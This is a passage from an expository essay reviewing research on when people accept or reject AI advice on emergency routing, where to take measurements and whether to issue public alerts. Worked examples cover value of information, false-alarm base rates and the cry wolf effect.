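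People can also respond to the reason for a recommendation without following the recommendation. Mayr, Templeton and Köster (2023), in *Designing mobile application messages to impact route choice*, asked 1,365 football fans, students and university staff how likely they were to take each of three walking routes through a Munich station. An app recommended the longest. Adding a display of the congestion made the shortest route less attractive both to the fans and to the students and staff. Among students and staff, it made the medium route more attractive in most versions of the message, but did not make the recommended route more attractive in any version. The participants were members of the public stating intentions, but an officer could react similarly. If she learns from the AI that the bridge is jammed and takes a different road from the one it recommends, a log will show that she rejected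 the advice, even though it changed her mind.

### Six testers in a simulated coal mine

Pollard's testers almost always followed the suggested route, but the test gave them little reason not to. Six people drove simulated coal mine shuttle cars in a web browser, in two sessions with 14 round trips per person. These cars carry coal from the cutting machine to a feeder, through a grid of tunnels with poor visibility. Between the sessions, Pollard added sounds, made it easier to give feedback while driving and let drivers report several blockages.

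| Tester | Agreement, first session | Agreement, second session |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle car operator, 2 years' experience | 100% | 100% |
| Mechanic | 88% | 100% |
| Supervisor at the coal face | 88% | 100% |
| Shuttle car operator, 12 years' experience | 100% | 100% |
| Cutting machine operator | 75% | 100% |
| Technical user with mining experience | 100% | 96% |
| Average | 91.8% | 99.3% |

Pollard defines agreement as the percentage of round trips on which the tester followed the recommended route without deviating. The 88% score does not fit this definition, because a tester who deviated on one of 14 trips would score 93% and one who deviated on two would score 86%. Pollard may have counted something smaller than a round trip.

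An adjusted rate, which excludes confirmed mistakes and the steps needed to get back to the safe route, was 100% for every tester in both sessions, so apparently no tester considered a route and deliberately rejected it. The cutting machine operator, who had the lowest score, struggled with the map's orientation and found the browser controls very different from those of a real car, and a wrong turn for either reason is not evidence of what he thought of the advice.

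The routes also matched what miners already did. Pollard trained the model on 16,800 artificial examples based on expert knowledge, covering three cars and seven destinations, and the model learned to reproduce all 21 combinations exactly. One tester said the suggestions matched the routes he would have taken. A driver with 30 years in mining, who helped with the design, said, "There's little need for AI. Drivers know the routes and procedures well." Agreement with the suggested routes is therefore weak evidence that the advice influenced anyone.

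The test also cannot show that the testers' trust was calibrated. Pollard reports no deliberately wrong routes, so testers had no chance to catch one, and Schemmer and colleagues' measure of self-reliance would be zero divided by zero. Pollard acknowledges that the model does not yet handle complicated detours around blockages well, which is where drivers would most need good advice and the ability to spot bad advice. He also reused the first session's trust questionnaire for the second session, so the study did not measure whether trust had changed. The rise from 91.8% to 99.3% could come from the new design, practice, or a few fewer wrong turns.

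### When correct advice breaks a familiar rule

Experiments with Caskade, a decision aid for avoiding collisions at sea, included wrong advice. When two ships are on crossing courses, the collision rules generally require the ship with the other on its right to give way and pass behind it. In the simulation this usually meant turning right, but sometimes a left turn in front of the other ship was better overall.

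In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) taught these rules to 72 psychology students, who each completed 40 encounters. Caskade made its recommendation after 16 seconds, and the student then had 8 seconds to choose a turn. The ship had to turn in 32 encounters, and Caskade recommended the correct direction in 28 of them. It correctly recommended staying on course in the eight encounters that required no turn. The students knew that Caskade was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. They received a score after each encounter.

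Caskade gave each direction three penalties between 0 and 1, for passing too close, losing efficiency and breaking the rules, and recommended the direction with the lower total. With invented figures, a right turn might score 0.9 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.5, and a left turn 0.1 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.3. Caskade would recommend the left turn even though it broke the rules.

| | Correct advice to turn right | Correct advice to turn left |
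|---|---|---|
| Students who followed it | 82% | 61% |
| Closest distance if followed | 63.2 pixels | 50.9 pixels |
| Closest distance if rejected | 24.3 pixels | 42.7 pixels |

The students were more reluctant to follow correct advice when it broke the rule, but they also lost less by rejecting it. Rejecting a correct left turn reduced the distance between the ships by about 8 pixels, compared with 39 for a correct right turn. A smaller gain from following advice raises the threshold for accepting it, so some of the reluctance may have been reasonable. The comparison is rough because students chose which advice to reject, and the encounters in which they rejected left turns may have differed from those in which they rejected right turns.

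Pharmer and colleagues expected students to accept more left turns if they knew that the aid had already considered the rules. They report that compliance with correct left turns rose from 48% in an earlier version to 61%. But in their introduction they give the earlier figure as 63%, which would mean no improvement. They are also inconsistent about safety. In the first experiment's results they report that ships passed at safer distances than before, but in the general discussion they report that the distances were equivalent.

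Even if the 48% is correct, the explanation may not have caused the increase. The first report of this experiment (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021) describes adding both the rules and incentives to the aid, and no comparison group used the same aid and scoring without the explanation. The earlier version is also hard to identify, because *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, and the algorithm in the second already took the rules into account.

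The students were poor at telling correct advice from wrong. They followed 72% of correct turn recommendations and 68% of wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treated as hit and false-alarm rates, these figures give a discrimination score, d′, of only about 0.1. Pharmer and colleagues wanted compliance to move closer to the aid's reliability of 87.5%, but accepting exactly that share of the advice is ideal only for someone who can pick out every mistake. A student who cannot spot the errors would usually do better to accept all the advice or none of it.

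"Correct" also meant correct by Caskade's own formula. When Caskade advised students to stay on course, they followed the advice 75% of the time, although it was always correct by this measure. Those who turned anyway passed the other ship at an average distance of 69 pixels, compared with 33 for those who complied. They gave up efficiency for extra room, as a cautious captain might.

A second experiment, with 56 students, tested whether a confidence score would help. Caskade was now right in 24 of the 32 encounters that required a turn, and half the students saw its confidence score. The score made no significant difference to compliance, safety or trust. This may be partly because it understated the differences in reliability. Caskade was always right on easy problems but displayed 75–80% confidence, while on hard ones it was right about 59% of the time and displayed 65–69%.

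The researchers had also predicted that students would depend more on the aid when problems were harder, but compliance fell from 81% on easy problems to 73% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones. Students followed 75% of correct advice and 57% of wrong advice, a d′ of about 0.5. Some of this difference may only reflect problem difficulty, because all the wrong advice came on medium or hard problems, where students followed less advice generally.

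Trust explained only part of the students' compliance. In the first experiment, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.45, so about 80% of the variation in compliance was unrelated to trust. In the second, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.67. All the participants were novices who had just learned the rules. Experienced officers may be better at recognising when to break them, as three of the four in Jose and colleagues' study wanted to do.

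### Advice that resembles the operator's own solution

Operators can have their own habits as well as formal rules. Westin, Hilburn and Borst tested how these habits affect acceptance in an experiment reported in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017). Sixteen air traffic controllers in Ireland first resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft by hand. Two weeks later, they worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was automated advice. Half the recommendations replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently. The researchers rotated the traffic patterns and renamed the exit points to disguise the repetition, and the controllers reported not recognising their own solutions.

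The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. Every recommendation would have resolved the conflict, so the difference of 18 percentage points is not evidence that they were detecting errors. Rejecting a colleague's solution may also have had little downside if the controller had an equally safe one ready.

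The controllers still rejected a quarter of their own solutions. A later analysis by Westin suggests that one reason was inconsistency. Controllers were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to send an aircraft in front of another or behind it, but not in details such as the direction and size of a turn. A replayed solution could therefore differ from what the same controller would have done that day. Westin also considered whether controllers were biased against machines. In a small follow-up, five controllers said they slightly preferred advice from a human, but the supposed source made no clear difference to what they accepted.

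*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes later trials of machine-learning advice with 35 working controllers in two countries. The system learned from each controller's earlier decisions. Controllers responded more positively when its advice matched the distance they preferred to keep between aircraft, but not when it was based on the group's average preferences.

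A designer could therefore raise the acceptance rate by making a system imitate its operator. Westin warns that this can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs. In the chemical release, a system that learned the officer's favourite roads would suggest routes that almost always seemed sensible to her, but it would probably also repeat her mistakes, such as a habit of using the bridge when the wind is blowing gas across it.

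### From routine driving to emergencies

An operator's behaviour on ordinary days may not predict what she will do in an emergency. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, 34 fire service personnel trusted self-driving ambulances less, and were less willing to ride in them, on emergency runs. They all worked at one station in Japan, and only one of them had used a highly automated driving service. They were answering about an imagined vehicle, and might respond differently to a suggested route that a human driver can refuse.

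Their views on responsibility changed much less. Twenty-one held the crew most responsible for a crash in routine driving, and 19 for one in emergency driving, even though the crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. If people expect blame even when a machine is driving, they may expect at least as much when they choose to follow its advice.

Difficulty had conflicting effects on acceptance in experiments that measured behaviour. Westin's controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in busy traffic and 57.0% in quiet traffic. The Caskade students accepted fewer recommendations on hard problems, and the deck officers declined most often in one of the encounters with several ships.

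Time to think may explain some of the disagreement. The controllers had 15 seconds for each recommendation while managing other aircraft, and Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully. The deck officers could pause and rewind the video, so they had time to think of an option the planner had missed. The students had only 8 seconds, but they faced one ship at a time and saw the result after every encounter, so they could learn that the aid failed more often on hard problems. An officer with three crews on the radio is in a situation more like the controllers'. She may question routes on a quiet day but accept them during a chlorine release, when closures change fastest and the map is most likely to be out of date.

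## Advice on where to measure next

The officer can judge a road partly by what she knows of the town. She has less knowledge to rely on when the AI tells her to send a crew to a school car park for the next gas reading. There may be no gas there and nobody to rescue, and the reading matters only for her later decision about the alert.

### How a system picks a place

A measurement planner starts with a map that gives each place a probability of being dangerous. One way to make the map is to simulate the release many times and count how often the hazard reaches each place. Ahmed, Schichtel and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-model ensemble analysis of JRODOS atmospheric dispersion models for nuclear emergency planning*, did this with a system that emergency centres use for nuclear accidents. They sampled weather from throughout 2024 at three power plants and ran three dispersion models on the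 same inputs. The evacuation areas depended on the model as well as the site.

Another way is to start from reports of hazards, as Choi, Stagg and colleagues (2026) do in *Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning*. They give every square of a grid a background probability and raise it around each reported hazard, steeply over a small area if the report is confident and slightly over a wide area if it is vague.

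The planner then works out the possible readings at each place a crew or drone could reach, how likely each reading is, and how it would change the map. It scores each place by the average improvement to the map, minus a penalty for travel, and recommends the place with the highest score. After the real reading, it updates the map and starts again. Many systems replace the full calculation with a shortcut, such as favouring places where both the estimated hazard and the uncertainty are high.

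The best reading to take next is the one that most reduces uncertainty about the map if the goal is information, or the one that most improves what the operator does next if the goal is a better decision. Choi and Stagg's planner has an information goal. Across 48 simulated scenarios, a drone that replanned as readings came in improved its map 15.9% more than one that kept to an optimised plan, and 48.6% more than one that flew straight between the reported hazards. Choi and Li (2025), in *Autonomous Air-Ground Vehicle Operations Optimization in Hazardous Environments*, instead judged sensing by the clean-up that followed. Their simulated drones chose which sites to measure, ground vehicles cleaned the worst ones, and the team finished in about 30% fewer rounds than with uninformed dispatch. Both results come only from simulations, neither of which included a person who could refuse the planner's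 choice.

A planner also gives low priority to places where all the simulations behind its map agree, even if they share a mistake. The three models that Ahmed and colleagues compared all assumed the same release, so comparing them could not have revealed an error in its estimated size. An officer who doubts the assumed size of the leak may have good reason to measure where the map shows no uncertainty.

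### What one reading is worth

The value of information is how much a measurement is expected to improve the decision that follows it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gas will reach a district with probability 0.3, and that the loss is 1 for a needless alert and 9 for a missed one.

1. Without a reading, alerting costs 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 on average and holding back costs 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. The officer should alert.
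2. A reading is right 90% of the time, whether or not the gas is coming. It indicates danger with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. She then alerts, and the 0.07 of cases in which the reading is wrong cost 0.07 × 1 = 0.07.
3. It indicates safety with probability 0.66. The chance that gas will come anyway is then 0.03 / 0.66, or about 4.5%. This is below the alert threshold of 10% that these costs imply, so she holds back, at a cost of 0.03 × 9 = 0.27.
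4. The expected cost with the reading is 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34. The reading is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.34 = 0.36.

If waiting for the crew to reach the car park adds a loss of 0.2, the reading is still worth 0.16. If the loss from waiting is more than 0.36, she should send the alert at once.

If the meter were right only 70% of the time, the chance of gas would still be about 16% after it indicated safety, so she would send the alert whatever it showed. With these figures, a single reading can change her decision only if the meter is right more than about 79% of the time.

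### Why good advice can look pointless

The two goals can rank the same places in opposite order. Information theory measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question in bits:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5. The information gain from a reading is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it. The table compares three districts with the same alert costs and the same 90% meter, ignoring delay.

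| Probability that gas reaches the district | Information gain | Value for the alert decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 bits | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 bits | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 bits | 0 |

A system with an information goal would send the crew to the third district, where the reading cannot improve the decision. Even a reassuring result would lower the probability there only to 0.1, where alerting and holding back are equally good. A system with a decision goal would choose the first district, because the officer is undecided there and either result would settle whether to alert it. She might well think that district the least interesting of the three, since gas will probably never reach it. Unless she knows which goal the system has, she can't tell whether its suggestion is a mistake.

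She can't judge the advice by the result of the reading either. In 100 releases like the worked example, the reading would indicate danger in 34, and she would send the alert she had already planned. In 63 it would correctly spare the district a needless alert. In the other three it would falsely reassure her and she would withhold a necessary alert, though measuring there was still the right choice. All of the benefit comes from readings that find no danger, which look like wasted trips in a log.

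To judge the advice on where to measure, the officer would also need to know what the crew would have found elsewhere. Researchers can score a simulated drone because they know the true map, which they hide from the planner. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) argues that comparisons of human-directed and autonomous exploration in real fieldwork should cover the whole investigation. An emergency service could make a similar comparison over many exercises, but an officer cannot make one during a single release.

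### Geoscientists and a walking robot

Putney, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Use Cases for Collecting Radiation Measurements with Unmanned Systems*, considered 21 ways first responders could measure radiation with drones and robots. They advise responders to work out before an emergency whether a survey would be the best use of the machine. Evidence about whether people accept a machine's choice of where to measure comes from other fields.

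The closest test took place among sand dunes in New Mexico, using robotic legs that measure how strongly the ground resists them (Wilson, Nachon and colleagues, 2026, *Legged Autonomous Surface Science In Analogue Environments (LASSIE)*). Three geoscientists, each in a different area, tested the hypothesis that the ground becomes firmer with distance from a dune. They chose the first measuring points themselves. Software then suggested more, both to fill gaps in the data and to test the hypothesis where the readings seemed to contradict it.

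The scientists accepted a suggested point in six of nine rounds (reported as 70%). They could choose among several points, so this was an easier test than accepting or rejecting a single one. They never chose the point that scored highest on the software's two objectives, although the software had been modelled on how experts choose. Instead, they preferred points that served both objectives, and changed the balance between them as data came in. If the software had offered only the top-scoring point, the acceptance rate might have been far lower.

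At a second site, on an icy volcano in Oregon, the software treated readings as about equally informative all along a line. The geoscientist wanted them concentrated at the edges of ice patches, where the ground changed abruptly. An explanation of the software's scores helped reveal the disagreement. In the chemical release, the AI might similarly recommend readings that help map the whole cloud when the officer needs to know about one school. The robot's software also let scientists accept a suggested location while disputing the reason for it.

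Nobody knew which point was best, so the test cannot show whether the scientists accepted the right suggestions, but it does involve scientists making real choices. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on a common method for choosing the next experiment, warns that experts may find a proposal implausible and describes how to let them reject it. Some studies simulate the human, so they cannot show how often real experts accept a proposal. *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) tested collaboration between expert and algorithm by replacing the experts with rules, such as always picking the best option, always picking the worst, or always following the algorithm. *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization* (2024) assumes when a supervisor will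 step in and what she will want.

### Inspectors who preferred their own picks

Restaurant inspectors also decide where to look next. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) describes how one city department tested their response to suggestions. The department gave inspectors randomly ordered lists of the restaurants that ranked highest by three methods: the inspectors' own predictions, an average of past violations, and a machine-learning model that also used Yelp reviews.

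The restaurants the algorithms picked had over 50% more violations than those the inspectors picked, yet inspectors were only half as likely to visit an algorithm's pick as one they had ranked highly themselves. This was probably not because they disliked algorithms, since the department had not told them that algorithms were involved. Glaeser and colleagues found some evidence that inspectors rejected restaurants that did not fit their own ideas about where violations occur. The air traffic controllers who preferred their own earlier solutions behaved similarly, but every solution they saw was safe, whereas the inspectors found fewer violations by following their own preferences.

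The inspectors might have had other aims, such as shorter journeys or catching more serious violations, but the researchers found little sign that they did better on these. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), concludes that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve other aims, without improving outcomes. Feedback would not easily correct this habit, because an inspector who visits the places she suspects will find violations at some of them but won't learn what she missed elsewhere.

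### Where to dig in Flint

The city of Flint, Michigan, had to replace lead water pipes without reliable records of where they were. In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) built a model that estimated each home's probability of having a hazardous pipe. Their rule for replacing pipes chose the homes most likely to have a hazardous one, while their rule for inspecting favoured homes where the model's estimate was uncertain.

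An inspection with a water jet and a vacuum hose cost as little as $250, while digging up a safe pipe wasted about $2,500. If inspections never failed, inspecting first would save money wherever the chance of a safe pipe was above 10%. At homes almost certain to have lead, digging without an inspection would be cheaper.

Flint's early excavations also show why it can be useful to measure in unpromising places. Crews dug where they expected lead and found it in 165 of 171 excavations. The researchers relied partly on such results to estimate that at least 20,600 homes needed new pipes, an estimate that proved too high. They asked for inspections across the city because the first homes were so unrepresentative.

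Officials gave the researchers wide discretion over which homes to inspect but gave the model less influence over replacements. This is a rare case of one organisation receiving advice on both measurement and action from the same model. The difference does not show that officials trusted the inspection advice more, because inspections were cheap and often needed no permission from residents, while replacements involved the city council.

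In 2018 a new contractor took over and stopped following the model. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that crews had found pipes to replace at 70% of the 8,833 homes they inspected through 2017, but at only 15% of 10,531 in 2018. The mayor wanted work in every ward and at every house on the selected blocks. The project manager said residents would not trust a computer model to tell them their pipes were safe. He also said his company had received only a map of likely areas, while one of the researchers said they had offered a score for every address. The contractor may therefore have ignored some of the advice without considering it.

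Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, report that the hit rate nearly recovered after a lawsuit forced the city to return to their model. They treat the low rate of 2018 as a loss caused by ignoring data. That is fair if the aim was to remove lead quickly, but when a dig found copper, the family still learned that its water pipe was safe. The two aims need not conflict. Schwartz told Michigan Public (2019) that he supported checking every pipe, and that the algorithm would make the best use of resources in the meantime.

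### Doctors and suggested tests

Medical tests are also measurements, and doctors seem to accept some suggestions about testing more readily than others. In *Decision effect of a deep-learning model to assist a head computed tomography*, physicians decided whether to order a brain scan for children with head injuries. The odds that they accepted the AI's recommendation were 2.7 times as high if they had first decided against a scan. They may have thought a missed brain injury worse than an unnecessary scan. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), clinicians liked a system that suggests missing laboratory tests for possible sepsis, but that does not show how often they would order the tests.

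In a trial called EAGLE, an AI read recordings of the heart's electrical activity and suggested an ultrasound scan when it detected signs that the heart was pumping weakly. Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, interviewed 29 clinicians from the teams that had followed this advice most and least often. Some objected that the patient already had known heart disease, or that something more urgent, such as cancer treatment, came first. These can be sound reasons, because a scan does not help with a treatment decision it would not change. Other objections were about the extra work. The alerts arrived by e-mail outside appointments, and one clinician said that acting on an alert meant an extra half-hour phone call. The themes did not differ prominently between the two groups of teams, so the interviews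 do not explain why some teams followed the advice more.

Clinicians did not have to accept every suggestion for the advice to help. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review, reports that in the EAGLE trial, AI advice left the total number of scans about the same but directed more of them to the patients the AI had flagged. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* pooled three trials of such screening and found 36% more new diagnoses. The scans were therefore more informative, but the review notes that neither of the two trials it describes was designed to show whether patients were better off.

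## Advice to warn the public

The dangers that justify a public alert are so rare that even a very accurate system will recommend many needless ones.

### Who decides and what the AI contributes

Usually only certain officials have the authority to warn the public, and which ones depends on the hazard. At the US National Weather Service, only forecasters can issue watches and warnings, as Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) note in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*. Local emergency managers send many other alerts, including those about chemical releases. The officer in the example has the authority to warn the public, so the AI's recommendation doesn't reach them until she approves it.

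An AI can help an operator detect the danger, forecast its path, choose the area to warn and word the message. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a forecasting system for hydrogen leaks during ship refuelling. The system estimates the leak rate from the first sensor readings, then predicts within seconds how the cloud will spread and how uncertain the prediction is. A conventional physical simulation takes hours. The researchers tested the system on releases in a confined channel. A chlorine cloud drifting between buildings in a changing wind would be much harder to predict.

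Choosing the area to warn also means choosing a threshold for the probability of exposure. An AI that includes every district with at least a 10% chance of exposure will recommend warning more people than one that requires 30%. The officer sees a boundary on a map and may not know which threshold the AI used.

People may not understand a warning even when the forecast behind it is right. *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, includes a message from a simulated ammonia release that told everyone in the "ERZ" to start "SIP protocols". Few residents would know that this meant sheltering where they were. Short phone alerts in the United States allow 90 characters and longer ones 360, so an AI that drafts plain messages of the right length could save time. The paper also reports that emergency managers become much more willing to use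 AI after trying it, but Snair and colleagues seem to have helped develop such a tool.

An AI's instructions can affect how readily it raises the alarm, even when its data stay the same. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested an AI assistant that tells members of the public how to prepare for bad weather. In 32 cases with no official alert in force, the assistant raised some degree of alarm 87.5% of the time under neutral instructions. It never did so under the product's own instructions, which included not inventing urgency. Both versions had access to official alerts. Without that access, the neutral version described conditions as calm or free of immediate threat in 26 of 69 cases with an alert in force.

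Fadurudeen built the assistant, tested only one AI model and judged the reassuring answers alone, so the percentages may not hold for other systems. But a system that advises officials could have the same weakness, and an officer who receives too many recommendations to send alerts could not tell whether the forecast or a missing sentence in the instructions caused them.

### Why an alert cannot be fully taken back

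The officer can send a correction, but by then people may have pulled their children out of school or driven into the path of the gas. Some will see the alert and miss the correction.

In January 2018, in an incident that did not involve AI, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. The correction took 38 minutes to reach phones. A review by the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, found that an employee had mistaken a drill for a real attack. One person could send the alert without a colleague's approval, and the agency had not prepared to correct a false one.

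Software can also treat a test as an emergency. All ten tsunami cases in an early version of Fadurudeen's dataset turned out to be test messages from the NWS. The assistant's software did not filter out such messages, so it could present a test to a user as a real warning.

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* describes a disaster-warning system that limits how many people a message can reach and allows a period for reversing it. The limit reduces the harm of a needless alert but could also leave out people in danger. Reversing a message removes it from the screen, but some people may already have left home.

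Delay is just as irreversible, because if the gas arrives while the officer waits for another reading, a later alert cannot protect people who have already breathed it in.

### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector assesses 10,000 situations, of which 1% are dangerous. It is right 95% of the time in both dangerous and safe situations.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
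| 100 dangerous situations | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 safe situations | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are true. As with the hypothetical gas detector, false alarms outnumber true ones because danger is rare. A broken detector that never gave an alarm would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a warning system.

If the detector caught 99% of dangers instead of 95%, the share of its alarms that are true would barely rise, to about 17%. Cutting its false alarms from 5% to 1% of safe situations would raise that share to 49%.

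The share of alarms that are true also depends on when the officer uses the detector. Once a tank has split and the chance that gas will reach a district is 30%, about 89% of the same detector's alarms are true. An officer who has learned to ignore it during months of routine monitoring would make a serious mistake by ignoring it now.

Acting on every alarm can be the right policy even when only 16% of alarms are true. In the earlier examples, a needless alert does 1 unit of harm and a missed one does 9, so the operator's acceptance threshold is 10%. Over the 10,000 situations, sending an alert at every alarm does the town 495 + 5 × 9 = 540 units of harm, while ignoring every alarm does 100 × 9 = 900. If a missed alert is only four times as bad as a needless one, ignoring the alarms is better, because it does 400 units of harm and acting on them does 515.

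Radiologists have a similar problem with rare conditions. An AI can perform well but seem inaccurate to its users because most of its alarms are false. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) calls this the "accuracy paradox", a term from earlier research. The paper reports a survey of 65 radiologists who had access to an AI that looks for bleeding inside the skull. Only 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought the extra time spent on them outweighed the benefits.

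The survey did not measure the AI's accuracy, so it cannot show how much of this dissatisfaction came from the rarity of bleeding. Only 21 of the radiologists agreed that the AI identified most bleeds, so some may have considered it a poor detector. Thirty-three trusted it when it agreed with them but only two when it didn't, so its disagreement would seldom convince them that they had missed something.

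Testing an AI only on disasters can measure how many it misses, but not how often it raises false alarms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates AI weather models on past tropical cyclones, and its ethics statement cautions that using the models for warnings would require tests that include cases without cyclones. Those cases are needed to measure how often a model predicts a storm that never forms.

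### Do people stop responding after false alarms?

The fear that repeated false alarms will make people ignore real ones is called the cry wolf effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, cite an experiment by Bliss in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. Responding this way can be expensive. If the officer in the example above responded to a random 16% of the alarms, the total cost to the town would be about 842, not much less than the 900 for ignoring them all. As with Caskade's advice, an officer who cannot tell which alarms are true should act on all of them or none.

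*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports some evidence for the cry wolf effect from a laboratory experiment. Participants decided each day whether to salt a town's roads against ice. The 354 participants were psychology students (PR Newswire, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 2015). Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. Good advice would therefore include many false alarms.

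In one condition, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%). In another, 38 of 56 were (68%). Participants who received the additional false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less. The additional recommendations themselves did little financial harm, because salting on those eleven days cost $11,000 and avoided $10,000 in penalties on two freezing nights. Failing to salt on just one freezing night cost $4,000 more than salting.

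In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance or decisions, and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, perhaps because the advice then missed more freezing nights. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more than reducing false alarms did. Lim and colleagues list this experiment among those that found no false-alarm effect, but LeClerc and Joslyn reported a significant, moderate effect. *Weathering Climate Change*, an experiment with farmers, also found that participants who experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds.

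Evidence from outside the laboratory conflicts. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Using data from 1986 to 2004, they estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in this ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They controlled for other influences on casualties, but they did not measure whether people ignored warnings, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways they did not account for.

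Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of warnings. Those who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, possibly because people who pay attention to warnings also notice when nothing happens.

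This survey was a poor test of what happens when reliable warnings become unreliable, because the average false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties was already about 87%. Roughly 30% of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Lim and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 804 people in which the actual false-alarm ratio did predict protective action, but not how common people thought false alarms were.

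People and agencies may also count false alarms differently. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) describes a storm that produced a wave of about 10 metres at one buoy and explains that flooding on shore also depends on the tide and the shape of the coast. People in a bay that stays dry may remember a false alarm even if the forecast was correct.

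False alarms may lead people to delay their response to later warnings. In Carnation, Washington, a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, and a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. One person's account cannot show how common this is, but in a chlorine release a wait of a few minutes could cause harm. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that high false-alarm ratios make warnings less effective over time, and recommends that agencies limit the damage by being open with the public.

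The officer's threshold depends on the size of the effect. Suppose each needless alert does the town 1 unit of harm through disruption and another 1 because fewer people respond next time. If a missed alert still does 9 units of harm, her threshold rises from 10% to 2/11, or about 18%. Only 16% of the detector's routine alarms are true, so she should act on them at the 10% threshold but ignore them at the 18% one. The research is not precise enough to determine which threshold she should use.

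### What forecasters and emergency managers say about AI

Weather forecasters seem open to AI but want to see it work for themselves. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, showed 16 forecasters a new AI product that predicted either large hail or the type of storm. The forecasters wanted to compare its output with observations and know when it failed. One described building a mental library of which models do better in which conditions, which is close to what Lee and See call specificity. Another would not believe in a model before personally trying it a couple of times.

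This way of building trust suits thunderstorms better than chemical releases. A forecaster may see dozens of storms in a season, while an emergency officer may face only one major release in a career. The officer could study the AI's record on past releases, as most of the forecasters wanted to do with past storms, but would have to rely on it far more than they would.

Wirz and colleagues interviewed the same 16 forecasters and 13 others about AI in general, and nobody opposed its use in forecasting. The researchers did not tell 12 of them until the end that the product they had been examining used AI. Several worked it out, and none of the 12 said that knowing it lowered their opinion of the product. The researchers acknowledge that opponents of AI may have declined to take part or kept their views to themselves. The forecasters were judging information that would help them decide whether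 to issue a warning, so their openness does not show that they would accept an AI's recommendation to issue one.

Forecasters also care about whether a forecast makes physical sense. Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 forecasters and meteorologists for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* and report that AI models have had difficulty spreading to other fields because they break physical laws. The European weather centre ECMWF tries to address such concerns with case studies. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes how the centre's AI model predicted a rare snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than its conventional model. A success like this shows that the AI model can predict an unusual event, but it doesn't show how many of the snowstorms it predicted never came.

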